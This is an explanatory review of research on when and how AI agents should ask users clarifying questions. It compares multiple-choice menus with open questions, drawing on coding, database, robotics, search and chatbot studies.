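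A separate problem is that the agent can misread an accurate answer to the right question. SWE-Clar gives a cleaner measure of this. When the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the models still described it incorrectly 3–6% of the time and incompletely another 2–15%.

To find out which missing information matters most, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real software bug reports. They divided this information into six kinds, such as error messages, expected behaviour, and steps to reproduce the bug. An agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 altered reports. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from the kinds of information present, and estimated how much each kind contributed to the prediction across different combinations (its Shapley value).

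Error information contributed most, at 0.183, followed by details of how to implement the fix, at 0.098. A description of the expected behaviour contributed 0.057. An error message often points to where the code went wrong, whereas a description of the desired result leaves the agent to find the fault. The margins of error overlap, so the researchers treat the ranking as a tendency.

A question about something important is still useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues called a question answerable if the full bug report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as an error trace or a version number. Unanswerable ones asked how the program worked internally or what would happen if somebody rewrote it. As agents asked more questions, a smaller share were answerable, and success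 levelled off.

This definition is only a proxy for what people know. Someone who reports a bug can usually look up their Python version, but if the report doesn't mention it, the study would count a question about it as unanswerable.

The researchers used both findings to train CLARITI, a small model that generates only questions, and tested it on 250 shortened bug reports. A separate coding agent received the replies and tried to fix each bug.

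| Who asked | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. Roughly a quarter of its questions were about error information, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's. By the formula above, CLARITI recovered 75% of the loss.

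A version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, barely more than with no questions. The researchers think the unanswerable questions cluttered the information the coding agent had to work with. Even the full version asked answerable questions only about 37% of the time.

### What training adds to prompting

Developers can try to improve an agent's questions by telling it to watch for gaps. In DiscoBench, a prompt of this kind raised models' average score for detecting ambiguity from 45.3 to 64.9 (measured by F1, which penalises both missed ambiguities and false alarms). But the share of tasks they completed rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

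Prompts can also change how readily an agent interrupts. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should disturb only to avoid a factual failure. Across 300 runs, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The gain from asking, measured by how much of each task it completed, fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. The second prompt therefore kept about two-thirds of the benefit with less than half the questions.

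Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, compared prompting with training on a simpler problem. Their models answer questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous, such as one about the amount of an "operating loss carryforward" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The training method, CIGAsk, rewards the model for correct answers and adds two other signals.

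The first signal rewards a good question. A fixed copy of the model estimates how probable the correct answer is, once with the user's reply and once without it. The reward depends on the difference:

log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

As a hypothetical example, if "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the difference in log probability is log 2, or about 0.69. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user just repeats the request, the probability stays at 0.4 and the reward is zero. The copy has to stay fixed because otherwise the model would score its own questions by a standard that changes as it learns. When the researchers used the changing model instead, its answers became much worse.

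The second signal adds 0.3 to the model's reward if it asks about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't. If the request is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for answering directly. This signal needs training data in which each request is already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer.

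| Method | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Prompt to always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompt to choose at each step | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Training on examples only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for good questions | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
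| CIGAsk without the reward for timing | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |

When the prompt let the model decide whether to ask, it asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. CIGAsk reversed this. The last two rows suggest that the model asks mainly because of the timing reward, while the other reward makes its questions more useful.

A user might still find the trained model tiresome. If 16% of requests are ambiguous, then in 1,000 requests it would ask questions on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its questions would be unnecessary.

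The results also come from single training runs of small models that answer questions rather than carry out tasks. They show that training can teach a model to ask selectively, but a prompt that fails on a small model may work on a stronger one. For instance, Sonnet 4.5 without special training asked more often about outcome-critical gaps than about benign ones.

### What simulated users cannot show

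All of these gains assume that the user knows the answer and gives it, which real people can't always do. Li and colleagues' database agent could ask its simulated user ten questions about a single query and get a tenth reply as careful as the first. Real people get tired and impatient, so the improvement from 64.9% to 88.9% may not carry over to them.

Simulated users also make mistakes, which could lead a test to understate the value of asking. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked each of the client's replies before the agent saw it. It sent back 561 of 4,418 for revision, and about 300 of those were wrong. After revision, about 58 of the 561 were still wrong. In the database study, Opus 4.8 played both the agent and the user, and a model may understand its own phrasing better than a person would. However, the researchers took their simulation method from earlier work and report that it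 had been checked against the behaviour of human users.

None of these studies compares free-text with structured questions in its main experiments, though another benchmark of clarifying questions may have done so. SWE-Clar prompts the agent to "propose reasonable options where useful", and the client confirms or corrects them. Each agent therefore chose its own question format, and the researchers did not report results by format.

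LHAW's instructions to the model that judged questions give mixed guidance on multiple-choice questions. They count a multiple-choice question as a fault when the missing information needs a detailed answer. But they also call "What file?" too vague and recommend a question that names two attendance files, one for April and one for May, which is in effect a short list of options.

Even a direct comparison of formats would reveal little if a simulated user gave the answers. Suppose the agent offers the three branch options from earlier, and the simulated user's full instruction is to delete only the user's own branches. The simulated user can check the options against that instruction, find that none fits, and type "only mine" under "Other". It would give the same answer to an open question, so the test would find no difference. A person with the same wish might see "Merged, local only", decide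 it was close enough, and press 1.

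## The case for multiple-choice questions

The simplest argument for multiple-choice questions is that pressing a key is quicker than writing a sentence. A user who wants merged branches deleted from both their computer and the server can press 2 instead of typing "the merged ones, and delete them from the server as well".

A list also shows the user how the agent has interpreted the request. Someone who typed "old" with age in mind can see from the first line that the agent takes it to mean "merged". The second line may raise a choice the user hadn't considered, since a person thinking only about their own machine would not have mentioned the server. Software can process the reply easily because it is one of the labels the agent wrote.

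In *ARCS*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue for multiple-choice questions in agents that query databases. They rely on the interface design principle of "recognition rather than recall". An open question requires users to remember which details matter and put them into words, while a list only requires them to recognise what they meant. Typed replies can also be incomplete or introduce new ambiguities.

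A quicker answer lowers *c*, the time lost to an interruption, in the inequality for deciding when to ask. In the invented example, a question took five minutes, while a guess about merged local branches lost one minute on average. If a list of options cut the time for the question to less than a minute, the agent should ask. But much of a real interruption may be spent noticing the question and then getting back to other work, and a list doesn't shorten either.

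### How Anthropic arrived at AskUserQuestion

Anthropic's post *Seeing like an agent* (April 2026), by Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, describes three attempts to improve how Claude asks questions. Claude could already ask in plain text, but the team felt that answering took longer than necessary. They wanted less friction and more "bandwidth" between the user and the agent.

The team first changed the tool Claude calls when it has finished planning, so that Claude could send a list of questions along with the plan. This was the easiest change to make, but it confused the model, which had to submit a plan and ask questions about it at the same time. The team also couldn't say what should happen if an answer contradicted the plan. In the branch example, Claude might submit a plan to delete the merged local branches and ask in the same call whether to delete them on the server too.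 If the user said yes, the plan would already be out of date.

The team then told Claude to write its questions in a set text format, such as bullet points with the alternatives in brackets, so that the program could turn them into a menu. Claude usually kept to the format, but it sometimes added sentences, left out options or abandoned the format.

The third attempt was a separate tool, AskUserQuestion, which Claude can call at any point and which pauses the agent until the user answers. Because Claude fills in a fixed structure, the program can always build the menu, and the team could make sure that Claude offered several options.

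The post reports the team's impressions but no measurements. Shihipar writes that Claude "seemed to like calling this tool" and that its outputs worked well. The first remark presumably means that the model called the tool readily. He doesn't say how much time users saved or whether Claude misunderstood them less often. The team dropped its first two designs because the model handled them badly, so this history is better evidence that a tool produces menus reliably than that menus improve answers. Shihipar doubts that the current tool is the final form.

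### How much information an answer carries

Information theory gives "bandwidth" a technical meaning by measuring in bits how much the agent learns from an answer. A yes/no question yields one bit when both answers are equally likely. An answer with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the agent learns more from a surprising answer than from an expected one. A question's average yield is the sum of each answer's bits multiplied by that answer's probability.

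For the branch question, assuming that every user picks the line that matches what they want, the sum is:

| Answer | Probability | Bits if chosen | Probability × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: merged, local only | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B: merged, local and server | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| C: inactive for 90 days | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| Other (meaning D) | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.41 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **1.74** |

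The question therefore yields about 1.74 bits, compared with a maximum of log₂ 4 = 2 bits if all four answers were equally likely. The calculation treats "Other" as a single answer that always means D. In practice, D is not among the possibilities the agent generated, so the agent can identify it only from what the user types.

By listing the options in one multiple-choice question, the agent interrupts the user once, instead of an average of 1.75 times with yes/no questions. If it could ask only yes/no questions, it would first ask "Merged local branches only?", then "The server copies too?" if the answer was no, and then ask about option C if the answer was no again. Half of all users would need one question, a quarter would need two, and the rest would need three.

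People who write clarifying questions seem to prefer the yes/no kind. *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared questions for search engines written by people and by language models. About 81% of the human-written questions called for a yes or no. With a baseline prompt, 70% of the questions from OpenAI's GPT models did too, but with two other prompting methods, about 73% called for a choice among several answers. A developer can therefore shift a model towards listing answers by changing only the prompt.

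The comparison with free text depends on how much the user writes. Suppose everyone who means A or B replies "the merged ones", while those who mean C or D describe their choice exactly. The open question then yields only 1.05 bits, because the agent still doesn't know whether to touch the server. But a user who types "merged, but leave the server alone" conveys as much as one who presses 1, and can also name a branch the agent must keep, so free text isn't limited to two bits. A list mainly helps with people who would otherwise reply briefly or carelessly.

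Several short lists together can cover many meanings. One of Hu and colleagues' examples is a request to "report the total revenue for each nation in 1995" from a shop's database. It leaves four things open:

- whether revenue is before or after discounts,
- whether it includes returned items,
- whether "nation" means the customer's or the supplier's, and
- which of four dates, such as the order date or the date of receipt, has to fall in 1995.

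That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 possible meanings. A single list would need 32 lines, while four separate questions need only ten options in total and would fit into one AskUserQuestion call. If all 32 meanings were equally likely, the four answers would provide five bits of information.

### Options and free text compared in database querying

Hu and colleagues tested this approach on a benchmark of 101 ambiguous questions about six databases. They reused many of the questions with different intended meanings, which made 311 tasks. (The paper gives the number as 331 in one place, but its percentages fit 311.) A simulated user knew the intended meaning. In the main comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini resolved the ambiguities in one of three ways: asking free-text questions one at a time, offering a single list of complete meanings, or presenting a separate question for each ambiguous point. The separate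 questions were multiple choice when the possible meanings could be listed and used a slider when they could not, as with the cut-off for a "high" transaction amount.

| Method | Correct result | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, at most 1 question | 31.5% | 20 |
| Free text, at most 3 questions | 39.6% | 27 |
| Free text, at most 5 questions | 39.9% | 31 |
| Free text, no limit | 43.7% | 34 |
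| One list of complete meanings | 28.9% | 39 |
| Separate structured questions | 42.4% | 18 |

Separate structured questions were about as accurate as unlimited free text, differing by four tasks out of 311, and took roughly half the measured effort. The single list did worst overall. It was about as good as the other formats when a request had one ambiguous point but much worse when there were several, as the arithmetic in the revenue example would suggest.

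The researchers defined effort as the number of tokens the simulated user wrote plus a tenth of the number it read, and the effort figures depend heavily on this definition. Selecting an option takes hardly any writing, so the structured method was bound to score well. The formula also gives little weight to reading, although a person has to read every option and compare it with the others.

The structured method also had the advantage of putting all its questions to the user at once. The free-text agent had to ask about one point at a time, because the simulated user answered only the first if it asked about several. At a similar level of effort (20 against 18), structured questions led by 42.4% to 31.5%, but the free-text agent could resolve only one ambiguity with that effort. An agent that sent four open questions in a single message might have closed much of the gap, but the experiment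 didn't include one. The structured method also depends on how complete the agent's lists are, and o4-mini identified every ambiguity and every valid meaning in only 31% of tasks.

Hu and colleagues also ran a small study with people. Eight participants who regularly analyse data used both a conversational interface and a structured one, in random order, with three questions on each. They then rated both on scales from 1 to 7:

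| Measure | Free text | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| Time pressure | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| Effort | 3.50 | 2.63 |
| Frustration | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| Confidence in the result | 5.25 | 5.38 |
| Clarity about how the system read the request | 5.13 | 5.75 |

All six ratings favoured the structured interface, which is consistent with the claims that selecting is easier and that options show how the system has interpreted the request. But the study had only eight participants, the largest differences were seven rating points each when summed across participants, and the researchers report no significance test. The structured interface also showed preview tables of the results, which participants singled out as helpful, so the higher ratings can't be attributed to the options alone. The study measured how people felt about the two interfaces, not how often they got the right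 data, and their confidence in the result hardly differed between the two.

Because software can read the answers, other database tools can do more with them. *AmbiSQL* (2025) adds "Abstain" and "Others" options to every multiple-choice question and files each answer under the type of ambiguity it resolved. It can then replace a stored preference when a later answer contradicts it, which would be harder to do with free-form remarks in a conversation.

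Lists of options suit databases unusually well because a database has a fixed set of tables and columns, so the agent can often work out every plausible meaning of a request. Coding tasks aren't limited in this way. For these, *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, partly by running code. A plugin for Claude Code shows the developer the unresolved choices and the alternatives for each. In the paper's tests, the method picked better questions than existing coding agents did, but the paper leaves its effect on developers' effort and code quality to future work.

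### A robot that asks when several options remain

A list of options can also help an agent decide whether to ask at all. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In the paper's main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

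KnowNo works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes up to four actions, labelled A to D. The program adds "E) an option not listed here".
2. The model gets the list back as a multiple-choice question, and the program records the probability it gives to each letter.
3. The program discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
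4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there are more, it asks a person to choose among them.

The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. The researchers collect *N* example scenarios, 400 in their experiments, and label the correct action in each. They then see how much probability the model gave to that action, written *f*(correct), and compute a score:

score = 1 − *f*(correct)

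A high score means that the model thought the correct action unlikely. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε. The researchers sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q*. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option *y* for which

*f*(*y*) ≥ 1 − *q*.

For a failure rate of 15% and 400 examples, the position is 401 × 0.85, rounded up to 341. If the 341st score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2, and the model gave the correct action a probability of at least 0.2 in at least 341 of the 400 examples. If the model then gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.3, only the two bowls pass, and the robot asks which to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, only that bowl passes, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

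New scenarios that resemble the examples should follow the same pattern, which leads to the guarantee:

P(the correct action is among the options kept) ≥ 1 − ε.

This probability is an average over all the example sets the researchers might have collected. To reuse one set, they lower the threshold slightly so that more options pass, and the guarantee then holds with 99% probability for the set they have. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the lowest probability the model gave the correct action at any step, which extends the guarantee to the whole sequence.

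The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. With a poor model, the correct action often gets a low probability in the examples, so the threshold drops, more options pass and the robot asks more often. However, the guarantee depends on new scenarios coming from the same distribution as the examples, the text describing the objects correctly, the robot being able to carry out the chosen action, and the person always choosing correctly. The first condition would be hard for a coding agent to meet, because every project is different and an agent tuned on one company's requests may face quite different ones elsewhere.

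Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in an office kitchen with a target success rate of 85%. They compared it with a simpler rule called Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a set level, and with a robot that never asked:

| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
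| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo chose the correct plan slightly more often than its target required and asked for help less than Simple Set. But the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. It also asked for help in two-thirds of scenarios, many of which the researchers had made ambiguous on purpose. In a separate experiment, where the robot sorted food in several steps, it asked at least once in 92% of runs.

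The experiments assumed that people answered faithfully, so they don't show what happens when someone picks the wrong bowl. Ren and colleagues list human error as future work, and also suggest that a robot could look for the question that would most reduce its uncertainty. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) applies this idea to databases. Its method assigns each possible meaning a probability based on the model's uncertainty and guides its questions by expected information gain, the quantity worked out above for the branches.

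KnowNo can also remove "an option not listed here" before the person sees the list, if the model gives it too low a probability. If none of the remaining options is right, the person can only stop the robot. The coding tools described earlier usually keep "Other" on screen, however confident the model is.

### Clickable answers in a search engine

The largest studies of people choosing from suggested answers come from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. For some searches, Bing showed a "clarification pane" above the results, with a question and up to five answers. Clicking an answer started a narrower search.

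*Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval* (Zamani, Dumais and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with five people who had tried a clarifying-question pane on four set tasks. They found it convenient, thought it saved steps, and said that "it sometimes cues the user to things they may not have considered". Another 24 people then used it for their everyday searches for two weeks and rated it 9.14 out of 10. Some said that questions about a product's features made shopping less stressful because they worried less about forgetting to check something. These remarks support the argument that options show people choices they might have missed, but they are opinions from a small group in a company's study of its own product.

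The same researchers ran an experiment with 2.5 million users in each of two groups. One group saw a clarifying question above the suggested answers, and the other saw the fixed heading "select one to refine your search". The group with the question clicked 48.57% more often. This shows that the wording above a list matters, but it does not compare a list with free text, because both groups had answers to click.

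Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied logs of 74.6 million appearances of the clarification pane. The number of options made little difference. Panes with two options drew 5% fewer clicks than average, while those with three, four or five drew 3–5% more. The type of question mattered much more. "What are you trying to do?" drew up to 500% more clicks than questions about which of several things the user meant.

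Some people in the logs may also have noticed an ambiguity only when they saw the options. When Bing asked "What version of Windows are you looking for?", Windows 10 got over ten times as many clicks as the other versions. The researchers suggest that most of these users had assumed Windows 10 from the start and realised only after searching that they hadn't said so.

In sessions where people used the pane, signs of dissatisfaction, such as quickly leaving a page or rewording the search, were 16.6% less common than on Bing overall. The researchers warn that this comparison isn't fully representative because Bing showed the pane only for certain searches. People who click may also differ from those who don't. Trained annotators rated 6.4% of 2,000 panes as good and 86.5% as fair, mostly because they could think of an intention that the answers didn't cover.

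Picking the wrong answer also does little harm in search. In 7.3% of interactions, people clicked more than one answer, apparently to explore. Someone who picks the wrong version of Windows loses a few seconds and can try another, and a user of Hu and colleagues' database interface can also switch options and compare the results. A user can't do this with an agent that deletes branches after the first click.

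A bad question can do harm even in search. The five people in the first Bing study weren't bothered by irrelevant panes, though one compared them to being offered hair curlers after looking at iPhones. But *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a large user study, measured search performance as well as satisfaction. High-quality questions improved both, while questions of low or middling quality were worse than none.

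### Buttons and free text in chatbots

Experiments with customer service chatbots come closer to a direct comparison of formats, since they let people answer either with buttons or in their own words. The results are mixed. *Design for Fast Request Fulfillment or Natural Interaction?* (Diederich, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) tested ready-made answers with 80 participants. These answers made the chatbot seem less human and did not significantly increase satisfaction with the service. The researchers think the ready-made answers might even have reduced satisfaction by making the conversation feel less natural.

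Haugeland, Følstad and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised experiment with 35 people, reported in *Understanding the user experience of customer service chatbots*. Participants who answered mainly with buttons tended to find the chatbot more useful and more pleasant than those who mainly typed. The format did not affect how human the chatbot seemed.

Both experiments are small, and seeming human probably matters less in a coding agent than in a customer service chatbot. Chatbots of that period also tended to be worse at understanding typed text than current language models, which would have made buttons look better by comparison. Most importantly, the reported results concern how the conversation felt, and a user can enjoy pressing buttons even when the chatbot has misunderstood what they want.

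## The case for open questions

A user who answers in their own words can reject the question itself. When the agent asks which branches to delete, someone might type "don't delete any, just archive the ones I've finished with". None of the listed options allows for that, because they all presuppose deletion. Another user might type "just mine, and leave the release branches alone because we ship on Friday". This answer gives meaning D, which the agent had not considered, and adds a restriction the agent had not asked about. It also includes a reason, from which the agent could infer that it should leave a branch called "friday-hotfix" alone too.

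Users can also type all of this into the "Other" field of a structured question. The argument for open questions is that people will say more of it when there is no list to choose from. (The next section covers relevant survey experiments on answers missing from a list.) But an open question helps only if the user has something to say and the agent understands it.

### Three kinds of question in GATE

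The main early comparison with human participants comes from Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In their approach, called GATE (generative active task elicitation), a language model questions a person and then uses the conversation to predict that person's decisions. They tried it on three tasks where people disagree about the right answer:

- which online articles the person would like to read,
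- when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and
- which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

OpenAI's GPT-4 questioned each participant for five minutes, using only one kind of question. Other participants had up to five minutes to write a paragraph describing their preferences. The table shows how many people took part in each condition:

| Method | Example | Articles | Bread | Email |
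|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cases | Should the system accept this particular address? | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Yes/no questions | Do you enjoy articles about health? | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Open questions | What are your hobbies, and why do you like them? | 31 | 31 | 19 |
| Written paragraph | – | 30 | 30 | 26 |

Another 61 people labelled existing articles as interesting or not, which brought the total to 388.

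Everyone then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read what each person had written and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers measured how far this score rose above GPT-4's score with no information about the person, and how quickly.

All three kinds of question reliably improved the predictions about articles and bread, but only questions about edge cases reliably improved those about email addresses. Yes/no questions beat the written paragraph in all three tasks, although the bread task had too few participants to rule out chance. Open questions did best on articles, where they reliably beat labelling existing examples. The significance tests compare the questions only with these alternatives, so they don't establish that any one kind is better than the other two.

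The advantage of open questions also depends on how it is measured. The researchers calculated a second score based only on whether GPT-4 gave higher probabilities to the cases a person accepted than to those they rejected. On this score, the gains were smaller, particularly for open questions, and varied more.

Participants rated mental effort from 1 to 7, and generally found answering questions no harder than writing a paragraph. They often found it easier, especially when the questions were about edge cases or had yes/no answers. The paper plots each method's accuracy and effort scores but doesn't list the numbers, so it is easier to see which methods scored better than by how much.

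Open questions may share a weakness with the written paragraphs, because people often can't state their preferences fully. Participants who wrote about articles rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7, but only 3.9 after seeing the test cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted "user@domain.edu". An open question about valid endings could have drawn the same mistaken rule, while a question about an edge case would have tested it.

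Participants in GATE could type whatever they liked in every condition, so the study does not compare free text with buttons. In one conversation, GPT-4 asked whether to allow subdomains, special characters or both. The participant said yes to subdomains, no to the plus sign, and yes to the underscore. A "Yes" button would have lost those distinctions. Free-text answers may therefore explain some of the success of yes/no questions in GATE.

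### Why the best format depends on what reads the answer

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) compared open questions with choices between two options. The study used only the article task, with 39 to 48 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles.

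The researchers' system, OPEN, uses a language model together with a statistical one:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features of articles that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The statistical model gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the reader likes it and negative if they don't. It starts with a wide range of possible weights.
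3. It looks for the choice between two options, each with two features, whose answer should on average carry the most information about the weights.
4. GPT-4 turns that choice into an ordinary question with example articles.
5. After each answer, the statistical model shifts towards weights that make the answer likely, and picks the next question.

To do this, the model needs to know how likely each answer is under any given weights. Let *s*(a) be the sum of the weights of the features in option a. Then

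P(reader chooses a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(a) − *s*(b))).

If one option scores 2 and the other 1, the reader picks the first about 73% of the time. One answer is therefore weak evidence about the weights, but evidence accumulates over many answers.

GPT-4 made much better predictions from conversations with open questions than from those with pairwise choices, whether OPEN or GPT-4 had selected the choices. But OPEN's own statistical model, using the same answers to OPEN's pairwise questions, predicted better than GPT-4 did with either type of question.

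A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information. The statistical model can combine that bit with all the earlier ones, whereas GPT-4 had to work out the weights from a list of past choices and did so poorly. A sentence such as "I follow science and tennis but skip politics" gives a language model several preferences at once, but the statistical model can't use it because it learns only from choices between two options. The better format depends on whether a language model or a statistical model processes the answers.

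Free text might not have supplied the weights either. When Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the ten features by importance, the rankings predicted their choices poorly. People may know what they like but be unable to say how much each preference matters relative to the others.

GPT-4's results favour open questions, and they are the closer match for a coding agent, where a language model reads the answer. The match still isn't very close, because OPEN's questions offered two bundles of topics and no "Other" field, while the branch options describe complete meanings of a request. A user who selects "Merged, local and server" has given the agent a clear instruction, so the agent doesn't have to infer any weights. Current models may also make better use of past choices than GPT-4 did.

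Participants in the study reported about the same mental effort with every method. Some complained that the open questions were repetitive, and one felt that the chatbot ignored their answers "as though it had its own 'agenda'". People who answered GPT-4's pairwise questions thought at first that the questions had covered their preferences well, but rated the coverage much lower after seeing the test articles.

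### Newer comparisons

Few studies have compared the two formats directly so far, and their results don't consistently favour either. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents that turn business requests into optimisation models, which are mathematical descriptions of planning problems such as delivery routes. A request might omit whether a courier has to return to the starting point, a requirement that changes the model. The researchers removed 178 such requirements from 100 requests. Agents could then question a simulated user, either with open questions or with multiple-choice questions that offered three options and a free-text option D.

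The main score is the percentage of runs in which an agent asked about every important missing requirement. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.3% with both multiple-choice and open questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better with multiple-choice questions, at 50.6% against 47.2%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 did better with open questions, scoring 49–50% against 43–45%.

All four models asked fewer questions when they had to supply options (Opus asked 2.9 instead of 3.5). They also made slightly more silent assumptions. Having to write three plausible answers to every question may lead an agent to stop asking sooner, but the experiment didn't test this.

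When the researchers gave DeepSeek their own method, which keeps a running list of gaps to ask about, it scored 67.5% with options and 53.8% with open questions. However, it asked ten questions on average with options and fewer than five without them. In the open format, it stopped too early in about 41% of runs. The number of questions may therefore explain much of the difference in scores.

The benchmark also doesn't test the main advantage that supporters claim for open questions, which is that users can volunteer facts the agent didn't ask about. The simulated user never does this, and the agent would get no credit for such a fact if it did. In the branch example, "leave the release branches alone" would earn no credit unless the agent had asked about exceptions.

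People might not give the same results. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in GATE, the methods that did well with people generally also did well with simulated users in the article and email-address tasks, but not in the bread task.

*If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues, 2025) compared question formats in a study of 50 people. Participants imagined they were about to meet a designer and answered up to 17 questions about the visual identity they wanted. Some saw only free-text questions, while others also got multiple-choice questions, images and colour palettes. Within each format, either a chatbot or an ordinary form presented the questions.

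People rated the free-text versions half a point higher on average for dependability, a scale that reflects whether they feel in control. The format made no reliable difference to how efficient the tool felt, although selecting an answer should be quicker than writing one. Answers from the choice-based versions scored higher for clarity, but that score measured legibility, complete sentences and grammar, so ready-made answers would naturally do well. The experiment did not measure whether a designer would have understood the client better.

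Other studies compare types of question but don't test menus. In *GuessingGame* (2025), a language model tries to identify a hidden object by asking questions. Open questions drew fuller answers than closed ones and were associated with higher information gain, but models seldom asked them unless told to. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tests how well language models interview clients about software. Exploratory questions uncovered unstated requirements more often than questions that clarified something the client had already said. Exploratory questions can be multiple-choice or free-text, so this result supports broad questions more than it supports free text.

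### The costs of open questions

Typing is tiring, and that affects people's answers. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people answered an AI interviewer's questions by text or by voice. Typed messages got shorter as longer interviews went on, while spoken answers were much longer and came faster. Many participants, especially those who had typed, said they would prefer a standard survey next time. A user may likewise write less in reply to a coding agent's tenth open question than to its first. Voice input would help those who are comfortable with it.

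Answering a long series of multiple-choice questions can be more demanding than answering an open one. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes a way to adjust assistive robots for people with paralysis. Participants found it much less demanding to comment freely on videos of the robot than to compare its settings in pairs, which took 153 comparisons. No coding agent would ask that many questions, but the study shows how one open answer can replace several choices.

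With open questions, users can also skip part of what the agent asked. Darji and Lutellier (2025) give an example in *Curiosity by Design*, from a coding assistant they trained to ask for clarification. A programmer wants a function that fetches user data. The assistant asks what data it should return and what should happen if the request fails. The programmer answers only the first question, but the assistant decides it has enough information. Without checking, it assumes the function should return an error message on failure, one of the possibilities its question had mentioned, and writes the code that way. A menu would probably have made the missing answer easier to notice.

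A vague reply has a similar effect, because the agent still has to guess. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tested models on simulated users with different personalities. All models did best with an "Expert Nitpicker" and noticeably worse with users who were vague or changed their minds. Good questions didn't guarantee good results, since the models still had to interpret the answers and combine them into a requirements document. Agents in the LHAW tests also misread some replies.

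Follow-up questions can make free-text answers more useful. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2019), about 600 people took a survey with open questions. Half used an ordinary online form, and half used a chatbot that probed their answers. The chatbot group's answers were longer, clearer, more relevant and more specific. This group was also willing to spend more time on the survey, but someone waiting for a coding agent to finish a small job may be less patient.

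### Combining open questions with options

Developers can combine the two formats, most commonly by adding a free-text field to a list of options. Ge and colleagues tested how much the field helps. In one version, DeepSeek offered three options and the simulated user had to choose the closest. In the other, the user could also reject all three and type a correction under option D. The field raised the main score from 44.7% to 50.6% and reduced silent assumptions from 0.77 to 0.69 per run.

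In 132 of 1,129 answers (about 12%) from the version with the field, none of the three options fit. The simulated user typed a correction every time, but real people may not.

Another hybrid is an open question with examples. Darji and Lutellier's assistant asks what data to return and adds, in brackets, "specific fields like name, email". In their example, the programmer asks for the name, the email and an ID. The suggestions show what kind of answer the assistant needs, and the programmer can still add to them. But they may influence the answer, since the programmer asks for both suggested fields. Student raters preferred the assistant's questions to those of the same model without the extra training. The researchers didn't compare examples in brackets with a menu or a plain open question.

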